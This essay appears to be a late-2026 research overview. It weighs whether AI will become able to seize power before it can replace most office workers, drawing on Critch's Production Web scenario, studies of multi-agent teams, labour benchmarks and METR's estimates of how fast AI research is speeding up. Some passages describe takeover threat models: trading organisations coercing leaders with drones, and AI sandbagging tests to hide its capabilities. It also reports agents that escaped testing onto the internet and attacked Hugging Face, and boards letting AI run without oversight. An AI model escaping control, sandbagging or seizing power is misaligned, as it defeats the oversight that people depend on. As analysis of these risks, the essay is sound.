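| | What it must be able to do | What it can do without |
|---|---|---|
| Management software | Run a firm more profitably than its managers and negotiate with other firms | A desire for power |
| Engineering software | Improve the other programs | The ability to run a firm |
| Robots | Build and repair almost anything, including more robots | Any idea of what the products are for |
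| The whole web | Make everything it needs and keep working when people object | A leader or a shared plan |

The robots in the Production Web need the most advanced capabilities of any single part, because the story's factories can switch from one product to another, whereas most industrial robots today repeat a fixed routine. The web as a whole requires even more, since a single missing input, such as computer chips, would leave it dependent on people. So although no single system has to be extraordinary, the Production Web assumes about as broad a range of AI capabilities as Kulveit and colleagues do.

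Critch also tells a much faster version, in which automated trading organisations take over the economy within about two years. These organisations work out private information, run anonymous news sites that influence public opinion, and send armed drones to encourage national leaders to comply. They therefore need much of the takeover capability that the slower versions leave out.

### How a group can beat its members

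Specialisation lets a group do work that none of its members could do alone. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a financial report. One agent finds company filings, another extracts the figures, a third writes code to analyse them, and a coordinator combines the results.

Groups of AI agents also have advantages over human organisations. A company can copy a good agent as often as it can afford to, the copies exchange information much faster than people can talk, and one coordinator can deal with them all without layers of middle managers. In September 2026, about ten thousand OpenAI agents worked on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. OpenAI announced that in 88 hours the agents had produced a proof that the equations can break down when a smooth outside force drives the fluid (Gusev and Bernal Neira, *AI Agent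 Swarms as Researchers*, 2026). The agents exchanged 2.7 million messages, according to OpenAI figures quoted by Willison. If every agent worked throughout, one agent would have needed about a century to work the same number of hours. The effort cost "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).

In December, Google DeepMind announced a proof of one case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture, a set of predictions from the 1980s about statistical patterns in number theory. According to Radar Digital's *DeepMind claims proof of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture* (2026), Cogentic, a system that coordinates many agents, produced the proof, guided by the mathematician Carlo Pagano. The result shows that a team of agents can do outstanding work, but without a comparison we can't tell whether a single agent would have failed.

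*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) compares single models with teams of agents. GPT-5.5 Pro, working alone, gave a wrong proof of a result in algebra. A system built on GPT-5.5, in which one agent wrote proofs and another checked them, found a correct proof in 44 minutes. GPT-6 Astra failed to find a new proof of the Hartshorne conjecture, a problem in geometry, even with an expert's guidance, but a team of agents built on the same model found one without guidance in 20 hours. Liu helped develop these systems and selected the examples, and the teams probably used much more computing, so the comparisons show that a team can sometimes succeed where a single model fails, but not how often.

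Agents can also catch each other's mistakes, as long as they don't all make the same ones. Three reviewers that each miss 40% of errors will together miss only 6.4% if they miss errors independently, but still 40% if they are copies that miss the same ones. In one of Liu's examples, three leading AI systems reviewed a number theory paper for 12 rounds without finding an error. A checking system built on an older model then found one, using one agent to suggest possible errors and another to test whether they were real. How agents divide the checking can apparently matter more than how capable each one is.

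### How a group can do worse

Teams of agents do worse than single agents on some kinds of work. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team that had the same tools, instructions and amount of computing. On financial analysis, which divides easily into parts, a team with a central coordinator scored 80.8% higher than a single agent. On planning tasks where each step depended on the ones before, every kind of team did worse, by 39% to 70%. A single agent has a full record of its work, whereas team members have to summarise their work for each other, which loses details and uses up computing.

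Mistakes can also spread when one agent builds on another's work. Kim and colleagues found that teams of independent agents amplified errors by a factor of 17.2, compared with 4.4 for teams whose coordinator checked the results. Adding agents tended to make results worse once a single agent could do more than about 45% of the tasks.

Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, collected more than 1,600 records of agent teams. Human experts developed a list of 14 types of failure from a sample, and a language model labelled most of the rest. The failures came from badly designed roles or instructions, agents misunderstanding or ignoring each other, and poor checking of the result. For example, an agent might repeat a finished step, or continue with an unclear task without asking what it meant. The teams failed at between 41% and 86.7% of their tasks, but they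 used models such as GPT-4o that are now far out of date. The types of failure may persist even as the rates change, since human offices have most of them too. Better checking improved the results with the same models, so part of the problem was how people had organised the teams.

Agents may also give in to each other. In forecasting tests described in *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), criticism from other agents suppressed a correct minority view. In another case, a chain of agents turned weak evidence into a confident forecast because none checked the earlier agents' findings. Conformity may be uncommon, though. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) classifies 3,211 failed runs and lists sycophancy, or telling others what they want to hear, among the rarest causes.

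Most of this research covers agents that work for the same user, but the firms in the Production Web have different owners and keep secrets from each other. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) identifies failures that occur only under these conditions, such as when an agent never discovers that another firm's agent has the skill it needs. An automated economy would have to overcome these failures, or at least handle them better than human firms do.

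### General ability without a general system

Tomašev and colleagues argue that human-level general ability might first appear in a network of agents that each lack it. They call this "patchwork AGI". For most tasks, a cheap specialist is better value than the most capable model, so companies have a reason to build many different agents. Common communication standards let these agents find each other and share work. The network could gradually become able to do almost everything a person can, even if nobody designed it to. It might also hire people for narrow or physical tasks while the agents set the goals, much as AI can direct a repair technician through an earpiece.

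It would be hard to tell when this had happened, because no single system would pass a test for general intelligence. Tomašev and colleagues suggest looking for networks that regularly solve problems none of their members can solve, across many fields. The change could be sudden if someone found a better way to assign tasks. *Role differentiation as ignition of a collective information engine* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a mathematical model in which better communication alone can tip a group into working together effectively, and tests of each agent would not detect the change.

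The argument that a network will reach general ability first has weakened since December 2025. Tomašev and colleagues could then point out that most models managed only software tasks that take a person less than three hours. The best models now finish tasks that take a person a week, and Kim and colleagues' results suggest that teams add less as single agents improve. One model might therefore reach general ability before any network does. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) applies the same idea to human-level systems rather than weaker ones, suggesting that many of them could form automated companies that are superintelligent together.

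### Markets that move faster than people

Experiments with AI traders show how hard it is to predict a group's behaviour from its members. In simulated markets described in *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), agents based on GPT-4 quickly raised prices above the competitive level without being told to coordinate. In other experiments, sellers colluded much more when they could message each other, and regulatory oversight reduced the collusion. In *Agent Bazaar* (2026), sellers instead undercut each other until they charged less than their products cost. An agent that offers the lowest price helps its customer, but if every seller does this, they all go bankrupt. Few studies have observed AI agents trading with each other in real markets.

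Much simpler programs caused a real crash on 6 May 2010, when American share prices plunged within minutes and soon recovered most of the loss. According to the two federal regulators that investigated, a fund manager had used a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts worth about $4.1 billion. Each minute, the program aimed to sell 9% of the number of contracts the market had traded in the previous minute, whatever the price.

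High-frequency trading programs bought many of the contracts and quickly resold them, often to each other. This increased trading volume without adding buyers who wanted to keep the contracts. If this raised volume from 10,000 contracts a minute to 40,000, for example, the selling program would increase its sales from 900 to 3,600. In one 14-second period, the high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold. Some shares briefly sold for a penny and others for $100,000.

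This could happen without any program malfunctioning. As *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) notes, accidents can result from interactions between components that all work as designed, so checking each component doesn't replace checking the whole system. People were too slow to intervene in 14 seconds, and the regulators took nearly five months to publish their explanation. But an automatic safeguard paused trading in the futures for five seconds, and prices began to recover. The exchanges later cancelled the most absurd trades. People can therefore limit a system that is too fast for them, if they set the limits in advance and someone has the authority to undo the damage. The Production Web has no central exchange that could pause it, and a country that tried to impose a pause alone would lose business.

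AI agents can also organise themselves in ways nobody planned. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills escaped onto the internet and turned an online service into a message board. Gusev and Bernal Neira report that investigators counted about 1,200 agents on the board over six days, and that about 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI said no human had directed these actions. Each agent was already a capable hacker, though, so the attack is better evidence of unplanned cooperation than of weak systems becoming dangerous together.

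### Where the owners lose out

In the comments on Critch's essay, Paul Christiano objected that competition doesn't stop owners from benefiting, an objection Davidson later made to gradual disempowerment. A firm whose AI faithfully served its shareholders would also automate its work, trade with the other firms and produce as efficiently as possible. It could then give the proceeds to its shareholders to spend on clean water or anything else.

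Christiano also thought that competitive firms could afford to look after people. He estimated that if most owners reinvest 99% of their income and one reinvests 95%, her share of the economy will fall by about half by the time the economy has grown 10,000-fold. The fall is closer to a third if wealth grows at a rate proportional to the share of income reinvested. In either case, she will be thousands of times richer than before.

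Critch replied that alignment is a matter of degree. At first, the board meets regularly with its AI chief executive to correct its decisions. These meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the AI to carry on without them, even though the AI warns that its decisions will match the board's wishes less closely. Every board would prefer that all boards kept meeting with their AIs, but they fail to agree to do so. Small losses can also accumulate. If each decision preserved 99.99% of what the owners wanted and the losses multiplied, practically nothing would be left after a million decisions. But some errors might cancel out, or the board might correct them.

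Christiano answered that an AI which keeps its board happy while drifting away from what the board really wants is simply misaligned. Carl Shulman added that governments regulate companies for much less serious reasons than human extinction, and would act if honest AI advisers warned them of it. Critch was less confident, giving at least a 10% chance that two or more societies would compete by giving up control of their technology until humanity died out this century, compared with at most about 3% for a world takeover by a single agent.

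Another commenter suggested that the disagreement was about how hard it is to check an AI's decisions. If a small team could do it in a couple of days, an AI that skipped the check would be only slightly misaligned, and competition would be the main problem. If the check took a large part of the effort needed to train the AI, skipping it would be an ordinary alignment failure. Gusev and Bernal Neira's experience suggests that checking can quickly become time-consuming. They let groups of agents work on scientific problems for a few weeks and estimated that a full review of the output would take months. They had found no major scientific errors in the part they had checked. A board with a similar backlog would have to slow its AI down or approve work that nobody had read, and a good record so far would make approval tempting.

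## Which capabilities are arriving first

AI that could run most of an economy and AI that could seize power would both have to do long, difficult work without help, so it isn't obvious which will come first. The case for an early takeover assumes that companies will automate AI research before they automate most other work. By December 2026 there was enough evidence to test that assumption, but not enough to confirm or reject it.

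### The case against research coming first

In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025), Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett expect AI to create far more value by doing ordinary jobs than by speeding up research. They say research and development has accounted for only about a fifth of past growth in labour productivity. Leaders of AI companies, by contrast, often expect faster research to be the main way AI changes the world. In his essay "Machines of Loving Grace", Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, lists five ways AI could benefit humanity, and three of them are kinds of research.

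They also think research is harder to automate than it seems. Researchers spend much of the day on things other than reasoning, such as keeping a long project on course, working with images and unfamiliar software, and remembering why earlier experiments failed. AI that could do all of this could also do most other jobs, so if they are right, AI won't be able to replace all of a company's researchers before it can do other work such as accounting.

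This is a better argument about value than about timing. Suppose the world pays AI researchers $20 billion a year and office workers $20 trillion. Automating office work would be worth a thousand times as much as automating AI research, but millions of employers would have to reorganise first. An AI company can automate its own research without waiting for them. If AI did enough of that research to double the pace of progress, better AI would arrive sooner, even if every researcher kept their job.

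Others expect AI to pay off in only a few industries. Kan, Megalaa and Patel's *GDPx* (2026) describes a benchmark built on this view. They expect the first trillion dollars of AI revenue to come from fields such as chip design, finance, cybersecurity and AI research, and they deliberately left out government, property and insurance. The best model scored only 12% on the benchmark. If they are right, AI companies will have good commercial reasons to improve some of the abilities that matter most in a takeover, and less reason to build AI that could replace workers such as housing officers.

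### What each side expected of 2026

The *AI 2027* scenario predicted that AI would speed up algorithmic progress by 50% in early 2026, while most people still did their usual jobs. Anthropic went further and predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* tried to make that forecast precise enough to test and judged it unlikely to come true.

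Erdil and Barnett's argument implies a pattern more than a date. AI revenue should come from across the economy, and research should not advance much faster than the rest of the economy. In podcast discussions, Erdil put the full automation of remote work about 30 years away, while Barnett expected AI to transform the economy in 10 to 15 years. Both sides therefore expected most people to have jobs in 2026. Most people do, which can't show who was right, so the pace of research is a better test.

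In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in February that progress on measurable predictions was running at about 65% of the pace in the *AI 2027* scenario. They raised that estimate to about 75% in July. Their estimate of how much AI was speeding up research was only about 17% of what the scenario predicted, but by November they thought this speed-up was ahead of the scenario. Either AI research changed a great deal in those nine months or the speed-up is very hard to measure, and probably both are true.

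### Whole projects and single tasks

The Remote Labor Index tests whether AI can replace a freelancer for a whole project. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI created it from 240 real commissions in 23 fields, including architecture, video animation and data analysis. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, the projects represent more than 6,000 hours of professional work. The AI gets the client's brief and files, and human judges compare its result with the one the professional delivered. The AI's score, called the automation rate, is the share of projects where the judges rate its work at least as good as the professional's.

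When the index came out in 2025, the best AI scored 2.5%. In July 2026, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported scores of 15.8% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. The Decoder reported 16.1% for Fable 5. The best score had risen more than sixfold in less than a year, but the best AI still failed about five projects in six.

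Even when AI can do the work, it might not yet be cheaper than a professional. The professionals earned about $600 a project on average, and the testers let Fable 5 use up to $150 of computing on each. If it used the full budget every time, each acceptable result would cost about $950, not counting the cost of checking which results were acceptable. At the same budget, it would need a 25% success rate to match the professionals' average fee. The actual cost may be lower, since many attempts probably used less than the limit.

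Checking the results required people. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and adjusted it until it matched human ratings of earlier models, but the judge then gave GPT-5.5 a score of 17.9%, nearly three times the score from human raters. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to produce an attractive picture of a bathroom, but its 3D model of the room was crude and misshapen. A judge could find these flaws only by opening the 3D model in the right software, a kind of work that AI agents still do badly. A firm that replaced both the worker and the reviewer with AI might therefore greatly overestimate how much its work had improved.

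GDPval, a benchmark from OpenAI, makes AI look much closer to replacing people. Its 1,320 tasks, such as preparing a legal document or a spreadsheet, come from 44 occupations in nine large sectors of the American economy. Experts compare the AI's result with a professional's. When OpenAI published the benchmark in September 2025, the best model matched or beat the professional just under half the time. GPT-5.2 did so 70.9% of the time that December (Arora, 2025, *GDPVAL*), and later results put the best model at about 74%. Newer models also need fewer turns. Artificial Analysis (2026) found in September that GPT-6 Astra took 24 turns per GDPval task, compared with 45 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

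The gap between 74% and 16% comes largely from differences in the tasks. A GDPval task is one piece of work and supplies the necessary information, while a Remote Labor Index project may combine several pieces and require AI to operate design software. Neither test covers everything a job involves. In *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) expect progress on both to coincide with real usefulness, but point out that a high score wouldn't mean AI could take over an occupation, because the tasks are too well defined and self-contained. A win rate also doesn't measure how bad the AI's work is when it loses.

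*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested AI models on tasks that Epoch AI does regularly, including graphic design and planning research projects. The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. That would save an employee a lot of time, but someone would still have to find the requirements the models missed.

Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, looked for signs that AI suddenly masters a few kinds of work while making little progress on others. They collected more than 60,000 ratings from experienced workers on over 6,000 text-based tasks and found mostly broad, continuous improvement. This suggests that AI's progress will affect office workers in many occupations at about the same time, and that they should have some warning. But the study covers only tasks that a language model can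 attempt, not the physical or interpersonal work that may delay the rest.

### Hacking and AI research

Some of the abilities that would help AI seize power are improving faster than its ability to finish a freelancer's project. In December 2026, the British government's AI Security Institute published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, which describes tests on the institute's hardest simulated company network. The network has strong security and no deliberately planted way in. Both models broke into it without human help in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. An AI had first beaten the institute's simulation of a small, weakly defended network only that April.

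The result shows what the models can do under favourable conditions. The institute had turned off their cyber safeguards, and Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that a setup error gave the AI a head start and that no security team was watching. A real takeover would have to succeed against people trying to stop it. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, but that is a small number, and an AI that succeeded only 78% of the time would have about a 5% chance of doing the same.

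Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of "Hard" challenges in hacking tests on real software and hardware, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any of the hardest challenges, rated "Elite". Hacking is only one part of takeover capability, and no test yet covers all the parts together.

Evidence about AI research comes mostly from the companies that do it. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its software, gentic.news reported. Anthropic's engineers were also producing about eight times as much code as before. But eight times as much code doesn't mean eight times as much research. Suppose research output depends equally on coding and on everything else, so that it equals the square root of their product. If coding rises eightfold and everything else stays the same, research output rises by a factor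 of √8, or about 2.8. This assumes that the extra code is as useful as the old code, which is unlikely if AI writes longer programs or programs nobody would have bothered to write before.

When researchers get more done, AI progress also doesn't speed up by the same factor, because experiments need computing power. METR therefore tried to estimate how much progress itself had sped up. Its staff worked inside Anthropic for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, although 1.3 or 3 times wouldn't have surprised them. On an index that combines many benchmarks, Anthropic's scores were rising 1.9 times as fast as before, and METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. When METR included models from all developers,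 scores were rising only 1.4 times as fast. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives more detail.

Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR had to describe some of that evidence in general terms, and thought much of it was open to more than one interpretation. Anthropic's statements also varied with the audience. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic claimed in its public August report that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research, but in a private version it gave a central estimate of just under a twofold speedup and considered a higher figure plausible.

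Doubling the pace of research is still far from doing it without people. In June, METR (2026) judged that Claude Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate leading research projects that take several weeks. On an open-ended task, the model chose poor measures of success and prioritized the wrong information. This supports Erdil and Barnett's claim that research takes much more than reasoning. But it doesn't rule out what they doubt, because research seems to have sped up while people were still making those choices.

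### Safe because it can't yet

METR also reviewed whether Anthropic's models were likely to cause a catastrophe. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed in October that the risk from the models as of July was low. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, not on Anthropic having shown that its safeguards or alignment training were good enough. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Their review was fairly light and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report.

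The judgment is good evidence that AI in July 2026 was not capable of a takeover. This reassurance lasts only while AI lacks the capability, so other safeguards are needed before AI gains it. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again found the risk from the July models low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the level of research automation that Anthropic had chosen as an early warning.

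### The November forecast

Five days after METR published its estimate, the AI Futures Project, several of whose members wrote *AI 2027*, moved its forecasts much earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. They define this roughly as AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than employ the best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

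Their main evidence is METR's estimate. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone makes it about 1.7 times as fast (1 + 0.8 × 0.9). They estimated that this is five months ahead of *AI 2027*, then used several methods to project when the superhuman researcher would arrive.

| Method | Projected arrival |
|---|---|
| Filter their full model for futures that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | Median of February 2027 |
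| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research judgment in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in how much staff believe AI helps them | Mid-2028 |

The methods agree fairly well, but they aren't independent. Most rely on recent data about AI's effect on research, much of it from Anthropic, so if that data were misleading, most of them would be wrong. With the figure of 1.4 for all developers, the same arithmetic gives an AI speed-up of only about 1.3. Staff may also overestimate how much AI helps them.

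The forecast also changed very quickly. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) had reported only slightly shorter timelines. Even the most aggressive version of its model gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress 1.7-fold by November. Such a surprising measurement may mean that either the model or the measurement is wrong. Lifland and colleagues say they published quickly because the matter was urgent, and they could not determine why their model had missed the acceleration.

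Forecasts for the wider economy are slower, though they often measure something else. An earlier version of the study by Mertens and colleagues projected that AI would reach success rates of 80–95% on most text-based tasks by 2029, at barely adequate quality, and would need several more years to become nearly perfect. When Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023, the combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, but the same chance of automating every occupation only by 2116. These forecasts are now old, and the 69-year gap between two such similar milestones suggests that the wording strongly affected the answers. Executives expected AI to cut employment at their firms by less than 1% over three years.

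These forecasts can all be right, because AI might be able to do every office job by the end of 2027 even if employers have replaced hardly any workers by then. American companies attributed more than 100,000 job cuts to AI in the first half of 2026, according to the Center for AI Safety's *The AI Wage Loss Dashboard Is Live*, but that is less than 0.1% of the country's jobs.

### Why the scores don't settle the order

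AI's scores of 100% on a hacking test and 16% on freelance work do not show whether it is closer to a takeover or to mass displacement. The hacking test covers a single network with no defenders present, while the freelance test covers 240 projects in 23 fields. A harder network or an easier set of projects could reverse the order of the scores without any change in the AI.

Whether AI displaces people also depends on how broad and reliable its abilities are, while a takeover might need only a few very strong abilities. An AI that can break into any network but can't design a ring wouldn't replace a jeweller, though it could still be dangerous.

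But a takeover may demand reliability too. If it takes five steps, and the AI has an 80% chance of getting through each one without being caught and stopped, the AI would succeed only about a third of the time. A firm can repeat a failed task, but an AI caught preparing a takeover might not get another chance. Still, a takeover has to work only once, while a firm needs thousands of satisfactory results.

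Displacement is also easier to observe than takeover capability. Some of it shows up in jobs, wages and company accounts, whereas takeover capability shows up mainly in tests, and an AI that could seize power would have a reason to do badly on them. A lack of evidence is therefore a weaker reason to doubt takeover capability than to doubt displacement.

### Three possible orders

If AI could replace most workers well before it could seize power, the slow-failure scenario could unfold much as Kulveit and colleagues describe, and people would have years to object. This order is likely if Erdil and Barnett are right about research, or if good defences keep AI from being able to take over. In either case, we would expect scores on whole projects to keep rising while the speed-up in AI research levelled off.

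If AI became capable of takeover first, any gradual loss of control would happen while AI could seize power at any time. It might do so immediately, or it might wait, as in *AI 2027*, while people handed over the factories and weapons it needed. If it were aligned, displacement could continue for years without a takeover. Gradual disempowerment would therefore still be possible, but the outcome would depend far more on alignment and control.

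Both capabilities could also arrive at nearly the same time, because both need AI that can pursue a long project and recover from its mistakes. Lifland and colleagues expect that AI that masters research will soon be able to do all other white-collar work. Even Erdil and Barnett's argument is consistent with this, since they think AI that could replace researchers could also replace most other workers.

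In a gradual loss of control, how long people take to adopt AI may matter more than a small gap between when AI can replace workers and when it can seize power. Suppose AI can do all office work by 2028 and could seize power by 2029, but employers take until 2038 to automate half the work. AI could then have seized power during nine of the ten years of displacement. Replacing physical workers would take even longer. Gradual disempowerment would finish before AI could seize power only if the gap lasted many years or adoption were far faster than it has been so far.

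There is fairly strong evidence that AI is becoming capable of coding and hacking before it can do whole jobs across the economy. The evidence that research will speed up before mass displacement is weaker, because the best estimate comes from one company and outsiders can't see most of the data behind it. Whether AI will be capable of a full takeover before it can replace most office workers is close to an open question, though it may be slightly more likely that the two capabilities will arrive together. It seems much more likely that takeover capability will arrive before displacement is complete, unless AI progress slows sharply. A lower estimate of the research speed-up at other companies, together with a Remote Labor Index score above 50%, would be a good reason to change that view.
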